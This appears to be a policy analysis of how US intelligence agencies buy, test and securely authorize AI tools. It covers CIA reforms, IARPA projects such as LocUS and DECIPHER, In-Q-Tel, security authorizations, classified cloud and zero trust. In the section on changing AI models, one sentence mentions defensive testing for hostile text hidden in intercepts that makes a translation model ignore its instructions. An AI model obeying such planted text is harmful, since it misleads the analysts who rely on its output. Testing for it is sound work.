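Intelligence agencies get AI from outside the government in three main ways. An agency can buy a company's product, IARPA can pay outside researchers to develop something not yet on sale, or In-Q-Tel can invest in a startup whose product an agency later buys. ODNI runs IARPA, so it chooses the research problems and the tests. It has less influence over purchases. It can set common rules and shape the next budget, but each agency picks its own products and signs its own contracts. The CIA oversees In-Q-Tel, though ODNI has sought to take over that role.

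### How the CIA is changing the way it buys

Formally, the Director of National Intelligence has strong control over the CIA's purchases because the National Intelligence Program funds the whole agency (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But the CIA has redesigned how it buys on its own initiative.

The CIA announced a new acquisition framework on February 9, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) described it as an effort to compete better with China. The agency is also vetting vendors centrally and simplifying how it authorizes IT systems. It promised a significantly shorter wait between defining a need and having the authority to operate a product that meets it. That is a sensible period to measure, because an agency can't use software it has bought until the software is authorized. But the CIA does not appear to have published how long the wait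 used to be or how long it is now.

Director John Ratcliffe described further changes on June 30 at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. The Directorate of Digital Innovation had become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The new directorate has no offensive cyber or open-source duties, according to CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reported that the CIA's offensive hacking is now a core mission of its Center for Cyber Intelligence.

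The CIA also opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of access for companies. Ratcliffe conceded that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with". He attributed this to its security requirements and its poorly coordinated approaches to individual companies, in remarks quoted by MeriTalk. The new office can fix the poor coordination much more easily than the difficulties caused by security requirements.

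Some coverage credited the office with more than Ratcliffe did. Collins (2026) wrote in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that the office had already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. In the CIA's text of the speech, Ratcliffe said that he himself had invited Elon Musk and leaders of the other three companies early in his tenure. He gave this as background to the office and did not credit it with those meetings.

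### Ratcliffe's case for "smart risks"

Ratcliffe argued that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology because one "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The agency would instead take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, he said that technologies such as AI and quantum computing were changing conflict, and pointed to recent operations in Venezuela and the Middle East that the CIA had supported.

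He is right that waiting has drawbacks, and an agency that demanded perfect AI would never use any. But hardly anyone proposes avoiding all risk. It is harder to decide which risks are worth taking, and an agency can only correct a mistake that somebody notices. A broken program written by an AI coding assistant will probably fail the first time someone runs it. But if a translation model drops the word "not" from an intercepted message, an analyst who can't read the original may be misled for months. The CIA can experiment freely with the coding assistant, but it needs to test the translation model before anyone relies on it.

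Collins also quoted Ratcliffe as saying that the CIA must excel at AI because "every algorithmic decision" affects national security. That is at least as good a reason to test carefully as to move quickly, and the existing rules allow both through trial runs and waivers. The setting also matters a little, because Ratcliffe was speaking at a conference run by a company that sells cloud services to the CIA, partly to reassure vendors that the agency had become a better customer.

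### The NSA, the DIA and the missing numbers

The NSA plans a broader reorganization around new mission centers, including one for AI. Collins, summarizing reports by Nextgov/FCW and Recorded Future News, wrote that the change was due to begin in October 2026 and be complete in January 2027. Anonymous sources said the NSA had chosen but not announced the centers' directors. The directors still had to submit plans for their organizations in September, so the AI center's duties may not have been settled by then.

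Less is public about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides military intelligence. Collins says the DIA, like the CIA and the NSA, plans to expand its use of AI. The trade site that published Host's August article ran another at about the same time on the DIA's "AI Sprint" and its adoption of MCP. MCP most likely stands for Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to databases and other software. If so, the DIA is working on letting models look things up and use tools, which goes further than giving staff a chatbot.

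Neither the NSA nor the DIA appears to have published how many of its staff used AI in 2026, which models they used or what the models cost. The CIA has made announcements about offices and procedures, but these don't show how much AI the agency uses, because a new AI center could serve thousands of analysts or a few dozen.

None of these changes seems to have depended on ODNI's new framework. The CIA announced its purchasing changes more than six weeks before ODNI said, in March, that its AI policy was still in development. Ratcliffe had reorganized his technology offices by the end of June, and the NSA's plan became public in September. ODNI had published no further AI standards by then. However, ICD 505 and the legal duties on buying a model already applied to the agencies.

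Collins presents the changes as a response to President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. That fits the NSA's timing better than the CIA's. The CIA's framework came almost four months before the memorandum, and on June 30, only 25 days after it, Ratcliffe described offices that already existed. The memorandum may have encouraged the CIA's changes, but it can't have started them.

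### Five short research projects at IARPA

IARPA's research programs often take several years. Its Emerging Technology Accelerator is for shorter projects that adapt new technology to a particular intelligence need. *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) described these as "lean, agile programs". IARPA introduced five AI projects to possible bidders at the Proposers Day on January 7, 2026, which had more than 550 registrants (IARPA, 2026).

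IARPA released the five on April 29. Its director, Russell Miller, wanted the agency to be "the front door for the IC's emerging technology requirements" (IARPA, 2026). The CIA's new partnerships office also offers a single point of access, so companies selling technology now have at least two places to start.

The table shows what IARPA wants from each project. Three rows draw on IARPA's draft overviews *ARCADE* (2025), *Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change (COSMIC)* (2025) and *LocUS (Location Using Sound)* (2025). The other two rely on IARPA's web pages *DECIPHER* and *MOVES*. Some details of MOVES come from draft passages quoted in The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA ‘MOVES’ to diagnose people’s neurological conditions* (2026). IARPA may still change the targets.

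| Project | Problem | Input | Output | Published test and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | Engineers spend too long finding parts for electrical circuits | Datasheets, diagrams, tables and graphs | A searchable database and a chat assistant that suggests parts and cites its sources | Measures of accuracy, speed and trust, without target values; 12 months, with tests in months 6 and 12 |
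| COSMIC | Commercial AI tools struggle to combine the IC's varied images and map data | Optical and radar images, weather, traffic and other data | A regularly updated model of an area that AI agents can query | 95 percent accuracy on benchmark questions, among other targets; 18 months, with tests every three |
| DECIPHER | Slang, jargon and code words defeat search and translation | Text and speech in many languages | Flagged terms with probable definitions | None on IARPA's page |
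| LocUS | Pictures and recordings often lack location data | An image, video or audio clip | The place where someone recorded it | Within 250 meters in 90 percent of cases, in under five minutes; 15 months, with five tests |
| MOVES | Clinicians have trouble diagnosing movement disorders from poor video | Video of clothed and partly hidden people | An animated skeleton and body, and clips ranked by likelihood of disease | None on IARPA's page |

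IARPA does not appear to have named the companies or universities that will do the work. Even if the contractors started in December 2026, ARCADE would run until late 2027 and COSMIC until mid-2028. Agencies do not yet have any AI tools from either program.

**ARCADE**, the most ordinary of the five, is meant to help engineers choose electronic parts. An engineer might ask for a voltage regulator that delivers five volts, fits a small case and wastes little power, and the assistant would suggest parts and cite their datasheets. It should also estimate values between the points on a published graph, but it will not lay out the circuit board. The evaluators plan to measure how many of the suggested parts are relevant, how many relevant parts the system misses, and how much time an engineer saves.

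One of IARPA's draft measures would reward either errors or slowness, depending on whether lower or higher scores are better. IARPA proposed to multiply the average time needed to add a document by one minus the share of fields that the system gets wrong. If two systems each take 10 seconds per document, one with no errors would score 10, and one that got half the fields wrong would score 5. The less accurate system would therefore rank first if lower scores are better, as they are for time. If higher scores are better, the measure would favor slower systems. Dividing by one minus the error rate, with lower scores being better, would fix this because the less accurate system would then score 20. IARPA called its measures preliminary and asked bidders to suggest others, so it may well have corrected the formula.

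**COSMIC** deals with the more difficult problem of combining satellite images taken at different times, from different angles and with different sensors. A program written for radar images may fail on ordinary photographs. The contractors must align the images, translate between the types and predict what a missing image would have looked like. Ashwini Deshpande, the program's manager, imagined two requests in her slides for the January event, *Commercial Observation for Spatio-Temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change* (2026). An analyst asks how many tanks there are in Ukraine, and a researcher asks for images of Jacksonville to test an algorithm.

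The predicted images are the riskiest part, because an analyst could see a convincing picture of an airfield on a day when no satellite photographed it. In the slides, Deshpande warned of such hallucinations and called for confidence scores to flag them. IARPA's draft target is a structural similarity of 0.95 between a predicted image and a real one that the evaluators have held back. That measure compares patterns across the whole picture, so an image could meet the target while missing a single important tank. Other targets are closer to what analysts need. An existing change-detection program should score 25 percent better on COSMIC's data than on unaligned images, by a measure that counts both missed changes and false alarms, and should find the changes in 25 percent less time.

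Under COSMIC, contractors are to build the data source, and evaluators will test it with existing AI agents. IARPA excluded building a new agent from the project, though Host's summary could give the impression that COSMIC will produce one.

**LocUS** has the clearest target. Its software has to work out where a clip was recorded to within 250 meters, in five minutes or less, with the location data removed and without a person's help. If the search area is a square 2,500 kilometers on a side, roughly the continental scale that IARPA mentions, a circle with a 250-meter radius covers about one part in 32 million of the area. Sound could help where the picture has few clues, for example if a video of a bare hotel room also picks up a station announcement from outside.

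IARPA has ruled out face and voice recognition, so the software must identify the place rather than the person. Users could still look for people with it. The uses listed in the draft include hostage recovery, action against human trafficking, and locating "malign actors" through social media or confiscated devices. IARPA's shorter web page, *LocUS*, leaves out that last use and mentions only "other intelligence and law enforcement use cases".

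**MOVES** has the widest gap between its immediate task and its long-term aim. IARPA presents it as an aid to telemedicine that will not replace doctors. Its software would draw a moving stick figure and a simulated unclothed body from a video, then rank clips of about 15 seconds by how likely they are to show a given condition. The Sociable lists six conditions, including Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and essential tremor. But IARPA also calls MOVES a feasibility test for tools that could assess many aspects of the health of "individuals and populations from open-source data". A doctor treating a patient does not need such tools, but an intelligence agency might want them to judge a foreign leader's health from public footage. IARPA does not mention this use on its page.

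In at least two of the projects, IARPA expects contractors to build on models that someone else trained. It wants ARCADE and COSMIC teams that use such models to be able to replace them with newer ones, and Deshpande excluded retraining an entire model "like Gemini or Chat GPT". The research route therefore still depends heavily on commercial AI. It gives ODNI control over the problem and the test, along with source code that the government can modify, but ODNI can't make an agency use the result.

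### DECIPHER step by step

The Persian translation model described earlier might translate every word of a message correctly and still miss its meaning. DECIPHER is for such cases. IARPA has described what the software should do but not how, so the following example is invented. An agency has a large collection of intercepted messages, one of which reads "The apricots are in Van, and uncle wants forty by Thursday."

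The software first has to detect that "apricots" may be a special term. IARPA's draft solicitation, as quoted in The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA ‘DECIPHER’ program* (2026), covers ambiguous expressions such as acronyms, deliberately coded ones, and new slang or jargon without a ready translation. New slang is often easy to spot because it is missing from dictionaries, but an ordinary word like "apricots" is harder. The software would have to detect that the writers use it strangely, perhaps by ordering apricots in midwinter and never mentioning price or ripeness.

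The software then has to generate a definition. It could collect the other messages that mention apricots and compare what people do with them. If the senders count them individually, hide them from border guards and keep them dry, "electronic parts" is a better guess than "money" or "migrants". IARPA is especially interested in software that can do this from only a few examples in several languages. A few examples may fit more than one definition, so the analyst needs to see the alternatives and the messages that support each one.

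The software should also add social and contextual notes, such as that only the drivers in the network use the word. Finally, it has to keep tracking the group's usage, because an outdated glossary would mislead analysts more than having none. The group might switch to "tiles" in the spring, or start using "apricots" for something else after an arrest. IARPA calls such changes concept drift.

IARPA wants the software both to interpret a short exchange and to search huge collections for messages that matter. The search is much more prone to false alarms. If 100 messages in a collection of one million contained coded terms, and the software found 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 innocent messages. More than 99 percent of its alerts would be wrong. IARPA's page gives no target for false alarms, although the false-alarm rate would largely determine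 whether analysts could use DECIPHER for searching.

### How In-Q-Tel invests

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a nonprofit company outside the government. It uses mostly government money to invest in startups, usually alongside private investors. Agencies tell In-Q-Tel what problems they have, and it looks for companies close to solving them. It typically buys a small stake in a company and also pays the company to adapt its product for intelligence work.

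For example, a startup might sell software that finds damaged ships in satellite images for insurers. In-Q-Tel could pay it to make a version that works on a classified network with no internet connection. Agencies would see the product early and have some influence over its design, while the insurers kept paying for most of its development. An agency would still need to buy the product to use it, and would have the same legal duties as with any other model. In-Q-Tel's investment gives agencies better products to choose from, but doesn't ensure that they will adopt any.

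In-Q-Tel is best known for its early support of Palantir, whose software helps agencies combine and analyze data. Its hundreds of investments also include the drone maker Neros and the satellite company ICEYE, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). In May 2026, chief executive Steve Bowsher told Axios that the firm would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy, critical infrastructure and supplying forces under attack.

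### The dispute over In-Q-Tel

In March 2026, Defense One, citing Politico, wrote that Gabbard was "seeking" to bring the firm under ODNI's management. By August, Host was reporting, also citing Politico, that ODNI had "finalized a strategy" to do so. Neither article reported that the transfer had taken place.

Supporters of the move argued that In-Q-Tel would serve more of the IC if it were less closely tied to the CIA's needs. Defense One added that ODNI could better track and coordinate the development of new technology across the agencies. The argument has some force, because an office responsible for all 18 elements is more likely than the CIA to notice when the NSA and the DIA need the same tool. But In-Q-Tel has worked with partners across the federal government for years, as Host noted, so the CIA's oversight has not kept other agencies out. Supporters would need to show that the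 CIA's requests took priority over those agencies' requests, and they do not appear to have done so publicly.

The CIA and other opponents warned that a transfer could disrupt In-Q-Tel's independence, and said that the existing arrangement served national security best. Independence is a weak argument for keeping the firm under the CIA, because a firm that answers to the CIA is not obviously freer than one that answers to ODNI. The risk of disruption is a more convincing argument, because startups and private investors need to know that the firm's priorities will last longer than one Director. The CIA also has officers and engineers who use the products and can tell the firm what works, whereas ODNI is a coordinating office that was shrinking at the time.

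A compromise would be to leave the CIA in charge of In-Q-Tel's daily business and give ODNI a formal say in its priorities. That would address much of the supporters' complaint without transferring control of the firm partway through its new investment strategy.

The plan's status is unclear now that its sponsor has left. Jay Clayton, who was Director by October, does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports it. Neither ODNI nor the CIA seems to have announced a transfer by early December 2026, so the CIA most likely still oversees In-Q-Tel. If Clayton revives the plan, he may also face legal limits on moving money between intelligence programs, since any funds Congress has already given the CIA for In-Q-Tel would not automatically transfer to ODNI with the firm.

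## Shared security approvals and shared classified cloud

An agency that has bought an AI model, or found one through IARPA or In-Q-Tel, can't run it on a classified network until an official issues an authorization to operate (ATO), which can take months or even years. ODNI intends its repository and reciprocity policies to shorten that wait. ODNI presented the shared classified cloud as a way to save money, but agencies gain much more from sharing a data center if they also accept one another's approvals.

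### How an authorization works

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to base their security programs on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's procedure for applying them is the Risk Management Framework. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traced how the procedure works in practice.

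The IC's own rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 503. The current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 25, 2024. It covers systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), a category that protects intelligence sources and methods, and other systems that the IC runs mostly with national intelligence funds. The IC's chief information officer issues the detailed standards. Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503* quotes a passage from the directive saying that these may draw on standards from NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems.

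For the Persian translation model described earlier, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Categorize the system. Staff judge how much harm a breach could do: limited (low impact), serious (moderate) or severe to catastrophic (high). A system full of intercepted messages would probably rate high, and then the authorizing official may not leave the decision to a deputy.
2. Choose the controls. A control is a security requirement, such as encrypting stored files or closing the accounts of people who leave. NIST's catalog has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems.
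3. Put the controls in place. The model can inherit many of them from the cloud it runs on. Carroll puts the share at more than 80 percent for applications designed for a platform that the government has already approved.
4. Assess the controls. An assessor tests them, interviews staff and compares the system with its documentation. The assessor may not also be the official who makes the decision.
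5. Record the evidence. Scan results, written policies and test reports go into a package for the authorizing official.
6. Accept the risk, or refuse to. The authorizing official, normally the agency's chief information officer, authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions or rejects it, and must give reasons.
7. Monitor the system. Staff watch for new weaknesses and report changes until the authorization expires, usually after one to three years.

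The approval applies to one system in one setting. Under the directive, officials must evaluate a system separately on each network where it will run, whether unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Carroll found that program managers and vendors often wrongly assume that an approved cloud or an earlier authorization covers their new use.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for officials or finding out what they want. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. Many officials care most about a few of the controls but never publish which ones, so a package can come back months later because a document is missing. Officials also have little reason to hurry, since they may have to answer for a breach but rarely for a delay.

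Nobody seems to know how long an ATO usually takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no benchmarks for the whole process or for single steps. The closest figure comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran to as much as 36 months. That is one firm's longest case, so it is weak evidence of the typical wait at an intelligence agency. Carroll thinks the IC can move faster than the military because it has flatter organizations and a single process. By Amazon's account, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that his agency had cut acquisition times from 12–24 months to under six, but Amazon does not specify whether this includes authorization. ODNI says it is "cutting redundant authorization timelines," but there is no published baseline for measuring the reduction.

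### What the repository adds

The IC has had a policy of reciprocity since 2008. That September, ODNI (2008) announced common security controls and a "unified approach" to approving systems, and Nextgov's *Intell community gets new IT policies* (2008) listed reciprocity among the subjects of the new directive. The Pentagon had a similar policy but struggled to get its components to follow it. In a 2016 memo, the Department of Defense complained that they "frequently do not evaluate the body of evidence" from earlier authorizations. It issued new guidance in May 2024 after complaints from industry. John Sherman, then its chief information officer, wanted to move faster and "not have to basically check everyone's homework" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon issues new guidance to address industry gripes about ATO process*, 2024).

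ODNI does not appear to have published the new reciprocity policies it announced in March 2026. Given this history, another instruction to cooperate might not change much. The repository is more promising because it addresses a practical obstacle. Carroll found that officials often can't search one another's compliance records, and some never learn that a reusable assessment exists. Even when they know of a useful package, its owner has to approve access by hand.

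ODNI said only that the repository contains "cybersecurity authorizations" for hardware and software. CyberScoop went further, describing it as a repository of all apps that have undergone a security review. The 2024 directive requires agencies to share both their authorization decisions and the assessments behind them, so a complete entry should contain both. If an entry contained only the decision, a second agency would learn that someone had approved the translation model, but not which version or how it was tested.

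The table shows what a second agency could do with a complete entry.

| First agency's evidence | What the second agency may rely on | What it still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests of the software | The results, normally without repeating the tests | Differences in version, settings and connections |
| Assessment of the underlying cloud | Shared protections, such as guarded buildings and network boundaries | Protections that the cloud provider leaves to the customer |
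| The official's decision | The reasons, conditions and restrictions | Whether the risk is acceptable for its own mission |
| Approval to process certain data | No right to that data | Its own legal authority and access rules |

Under the directive, IC elements must accept one another's security assessments "to the maximum extent practical" unless the receiving official considers more testing necessary. They should still test differences in configuration. The directive uses the looser word "leverage" for assessments from the rest of the Department of War, and only if the department's standards are consistent with the IC's. The wording is firmest for foreign governments. IC elements "shall accept" the authorization decisions that Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) make for their own systems holding US intelligence at an equivalent classification.

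### What reuse could save

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a full assessment of the translation model costs *C*, and an agency that reuses another's assessment spends 20 percent of *C* on reading the evidence and testing the differences. Ten agencies working separately would pay 10*C*. With reuse, the first pays *C* and the other nine pay 0.2*C* each:

*C* + (9 × 0.2*C*) = 2.8*C*

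The ten agencies save 72 percent. If three of the nine read the evidence, reject it and carry out full assessments, the total rises to 5.8*C* and the saving falls to 42 percent. Trying reuse first is still worthwhile unless it fails more than 80 percent of the time, because a failed attempt wastes 0.2*C* and a successful one saves 0.8*C*.

The first agency to assess a product saves nothing, because it pays *C* in either case and may pay more to prepare its evidence for other agencies. Every agency therefore has some reason to wait for another to go first. The Director could use the budget to compensate agencies that are the first to assess widely used products.

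Reuse also saves proportionally less time than money if most of the delay is spent waiting for a decision. Suppose the assessment takes two months and the package then waits six months for a decision. Cutting the assessment time by 80 percent shortens the total from eight months to 6.4.

### Where reciprocity fails

The most sensible reason to reject another agency's evidence is a difference in configuration. The first agency may have run the translation model on an isolated server for 20 linguists. If a second agency connects it to a database that 5,000 people use, the earlier software tests may still be valid, but nobody has tested the connection or considered what one careless user could expose.

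Evidence also goes out of date. Carroll quotes Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, comparing an authorization to a "snapshot in time". A repository could make this worse by keeping old assessments permanently and making them look official. Each entry needs at least a version number, a date and a way to warn everyone who relied on it when somebody finds a flaw.

The second official remains answerable for the risk even when the systems are identical and the evidence is fresh. Under ODNI's directive, that official may order more tests whenever they seem necessary and reports to the head of the agency, who has ultimate responsibility. An official who can't resolve a disagreement with another agency must refer it to the IC's chief information officer. The directive mentions adjudicating such disputes, but its procedure ends with a recommendation to the head of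 the agency concerned. ODNI can press a reluctant agency to accept another's work, but this procedure gives it no clear power to compel acceptance.

Some of that reluctance is reasonable. The directive itself warns that, because the IC's systems are interconnected, a risk accepted by one element "is effectively accepted by all IC elements". An agency with strict assessors might well worry about relying on lax ones elsewhere.

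Carroll would go much further than current policy. She proposes that the IC and the Department of War presume that an existing authorization is adequate for defined classes of systems, with a list of exceptions such as nuclear command and control. After deployment, AI would continuously test the systems for flaws by attacking them. Her proposal would save the most time for products that many units use in similar ways. But it would spread the consequences of a bad first assessment, and it depends on automated testers that can find flaws the human assessors missed.

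Carroll also warns about gathering data on the weaknesses of many systems in one place. She is writing about AI agents that would read the government's various repositories, but the warning also applies to ODNI's repository if it contains full assessments, because a spy who got in would learn the IC's weak points. ODNI could reduce the danger by letting all agencies search a list of authorized products while restricting access to the detailed test results, though every restriction brings back some of the delay the repository was supposed to remove.

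Separate chains of authority also complicate reciprocity with the Department of War. A military system that processes SCI needs both an IC authorization and a military one, though a few military officials have authority from both sides. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act created mandatory timelines, appeals and written explanations for delays in the military's process, but Carroll points out that these do not bind IC officials. A program could therefore get its military approval on time and still have to wait for the IC's.

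### AI models that keep changing

AI models are hard to approve because they are updated frequently. If an assessment and decision take six months and the vendor releases a new model every three, the agency will be about two releases behind when it gets approval. It can then keep analysts on the older model or accept updates that may invalidate part of the evidence from the assessment.

If a vendor replaces a translation model's weights but the server, user accounts and encryption stay the same, most of the old security assessment still applies. The agency needs to repeat the tests of the model's behavior, such as whether hostile text hidden in an intercept can make it ignore instructions. Agencies could share results between these security tests and the accuracy tests they run before a purchase. It would make sense for the repository to hold separate entries for the model and the system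 around it, so that agencies don't have to reassess both when only one changes.

Existing practice makes this difficult. Carroll found that assessors often lack experience with AI and may ask for documents that make no sense for a model or that nobody can produce. Military rules may require a new review after a "significant" change but don't define the term precisely. A vendor may call new weights a routine update even though the model now answers some questions quite differently.

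For ordinary software, the Pentagon has an alternative called continuous authorization. An official approves the process that builds, tests and releases the software, so developers can release updates without a new authorization each time. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using it in 2018, and the Pentagon adopted department-wide criteria in 2024. This could work for AI too, but automated tests can sample only a small part of what a model might do. An agency would have more reason to trust continuous authorization for a model that only translates text than for one that can also delete files or send messages.

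### Who supplies the classified cloud

In a commercial cloud, customers rent computing power in a company's data centers. For classified work, the company builds separate facilities with stricter rules on data handling, isolation from commercial projects and the nationality of employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025).

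Amazon Web Services (AWS) has provided classified cloud services the longest. In 2013 it won C2S, a $600 million CIA contract to supply all the intelligence agencies. It opened its first Secret cloud region in 2017 and now runs several Top Secret ones, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are all on both C2E, the IC's later cloud contract, and the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. IBM is also on C2E.

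AI needs computing inside classified facilities because a model has to receive the data it works on. If an analyst pasted a Top Secret intercept into a public chatbot for translation, the intercept would leave the classified network. Agencies therefore have to run models for classified work on their classified networks. A small translation model might run on one server in an agency's own building, but the largest models need many specialized chips, along with the power and cooling to run them. Bloomberg Government reported in November 2025 that Amazon would spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of additional computing capacity for federal agencies, with construction to start in 2026. The plan covers unclassified government cloud regions as well as Secret and Top Secret ones.

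Companies that develop classified software need such computing too. In June 2026, AWS opened a Secret-level cloud for contractors' own classified work, with Northrop Grumman as the first contractor to use it. AWS executive Dave Levy said it would cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days. An agency would still have to authorize the application that a contractor built there.

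An AWS employee told Carroll that the ATO process also delays the release of more secure designs to the company's government and classified regions. Amazon has a commercial interest in faster approval, but if the employee is right, an agency that moves to a classified cloud may get older services than a bank using Amazon's commercial cloud.

ODNI has not disclosed which company or contract its arrangement with the Department of War involves. "Joint use" most likely means that IC and military organizations rent space in the same classified data centers instead of each paying for its own. They can do this without sharing data, since a data center can keep its customers' systems apart. The directive also says that accepting another agency's security approval does not give access to that agency's information. However, the IC and the military lose some of the benefit of sharing a data center if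 each insists on a full assessment of it.

### Amazon's $1 billion offer

On June 30, 2026, at the conference where Ratcliffe spoke, Amazon announced up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move work to its cloud. An agency receives credits after it moves a qualifying system. The offer, called the Intelligence Community Accelerated Modernization Framework, runs through October 2030 under Amazon's existing C2E contract. SC Media reported that the CIA plans to use the offer.

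Amazon modeled the program on a separate agreement for other parts of the government. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced up to $1 billion in Amazon credits for civilian agencies, which they could also use for training (GSA, 2025).

The new program is closer to a discount for the agencies, though Washington Technology called it an investment. Amazon has not published how it calculates the credits or which systems qualify. If agencies used the full $1 billion, the credits would average about $230 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of the yearly request for the National Intelligence Program.

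The credits may still matter to an agency that wants to leave an old data center but can't afford to pay for the old and new systems at once. Amazon also presents the program as an escape from "rigid vendor lock-in", but agencies can earn the credits only by moving to Amazon. Moving again later would mean new migration costs and perhaps new authorizations, so an agency should also compare prices for the years after 2030.

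### Did joint use cut costs in half?

ODNI claimed that joint use of classified cloud data centers was "cutting costs in half" and would "ultimately" save hundreds of millions of dollars. It didn't say which costs fell, over what period or compared with what. Curran, reporting for MeriTalk, repeated the claim without adding figures.

The amounts are plausible. If joint use halves costs, a saving of $300 million implies a bill of $600 million without it. The CIA's 2013 contract with Amazon was worth that much, and later cloud contracts run to billions. However, the word "ultimately" suggests that much of the saving was still a forecast in March 2026.

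Sharing a data center could halve the cost of the building, but halving the total cost would be harder, because the IC and the Department of War would each still have to pay for the computing they use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classified data center costs $100 million to build and secure, and that each would use $60 million of computing. Two separate centers would cost $320 million in total and a shared one $220 million, a saving of 31 percent. Sharing would halve the total only if nearly all the costs were fixed, or if it also made computing much cheaper.

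ODNI may also have counted only the IC's share of the cost. If the IC had already planned a data center and the Department of War agreed to pay half, the IC's cost would fall by 50 percent. Taxpayers would save that money only if the department would otherwise have paid for its own center; if not, half the cost would just move to the department's budget.

Amazon announced its credits three months after the savings claim, so they can't explain it. If ODNI later reports larger cloud savings, it should list the credits separately, because they are a vendor discount and not a result of sharing data centers. It could also publish the period the savings cover and the alternative used to calculate them without revealing where the data centers are.

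## Zero trust and automated threat hunting

An authorization to operate lets a system onto a network. Zero trust governs who may read what once the system is running, and threat hunters look for intruders who have got past those controls. ODNI claimed progress on both zero trust and threat hunting in March 2026.

### Checking every request

Older networks concentrate their security at the edge. A firewall and a login page keep strangers out, but anyone who gets past them can reach many of the machines inside. An intruder who steals a clerk's password can log in once and then reach servers that the clerk never uses.

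Being inside a zero trust network does not by itself give a user access to its resources. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, written for civilian agencies, quotes the Pentagon's description of the change as a shift from checking once at the perimeter to "continual verification of each user, device, application, and transaction". Designers also divide the network into small segments with controls between them, which limits how far an intruder can move.

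Suppose a DIA analyst is studying a foreign missile factory and asks for an NSA report on intercepted calls. The example is invented, but a zero trust system would handle the request roughly like this:

1. Identity. The analyst logs in with a smart card and a PIN. The DIA vouches for her in a form that the NSA's system can verify.
2. Device. The system checks that her computer belongs to the DIA, has current security updates and shows no sign of tampering.
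3. Clearance. It looks up how secret the material she may see can be, and which specially restricted programs she has access to.
4. Need to know. It checks whether her work requires this information, for example by finding her on a list of people assigned to foreign missiles.
5. Labels. It reads the report's labels, which give the classification, any special restrictions and any limits the NSA has set on sharing.
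6. Decision. One component compares all this with the rules. Another, the policy enforcement point, then releases the report, releases a version without its most sensitive paragraphs, or refuses.
7. Log. The system records who asked for what, when, from which device and with what result.

If a user asks for a second report, the checks start again. If her computer's security software stops working, she should lose access soon afterwards.

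Need to know is the hardest check to automate because it depends on a judgment about what somebody is currently working on. A system can look up a clearance in a database, but a list of assignments is only a rough substitute for that judgment. Analysts lose days asking for exceptions if the lists are too short, and the system approves almost every request if they are too long.

### Why ODNI calls the strategy data-centric

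ODNI wants a data-centric defense, in which access rules stay attached to a document wherever it goes. A network-centric defense guards the place where the document is stored, so a copy that leaves that place loses its protection. The C4ISRNet opinion article *Intelligence community's IT roadmap shows way to a data-centric future* (2024) pointed to ODNI's Trusted Data Format as a way to attach these rules. The format packages a file with its labels and can keep the contents encrypted until a system approves the reader.

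In its 2024 roadmap, ODNI was too optimistic in hoping that protecting data at the source would effectively make any breach a "non-event". An intruder who takes over an analyst's account and computer could still read whatever the analyst can, which might be a great deal.

The design also depends on accurate labels. If a report has no labels, the system must either refuse everyone, including analysts who need the intelligence, or fall back on a looser rule and risk a leak. A label that is too lax is more dangerous than one that is too strict, which someone will probably complain about. With a lax label, every check works as designed and the log shows a proper approval even though the wrong person has read the report, so nobody has a reason to complain.

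ODNI's roadmap acknowledged that IC data was "not systemically tagged" and often took on the classification of the system that held it. An unclassified news article stored on a Top Secret network could therefore end up with a Top Secret label. A year earlier, ODNI's *IC Data Strategy 2023-2025* had conceded that the agencies had "not significantly prioritized data" as an asset. ODNI's *IC IE Data Strategy* for 2017–2021 had already included a goal of rewarding "data-centric behaviors".

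Software could help label old files, but a program that labeled 10 million documents with 99 percent accuracy would mislabel 100,000 of them. The roadmap called for common standards for a data-centric system by fiscal 2026 and supporting tools by fiscal 2027. ODNI did not mention labeling in its March 2026 release. Progress on labeling would be a better measure than a new strategy document of whether the agencies can protect data this way.

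### What is public about the IC's plan

The roadmap cites the *Intelligence Community Zero Trust Strategy 2023–2028* and gives its main dates, but it includes little detail about what an agency must do to reach each stage. After the "basic" and "intermediate" stages, agencies are to enforce zero trust within their protected enclaves in fiscal 2028. Pilots for the "advanced" stage are tentatively due to begin on September 30, 2029.

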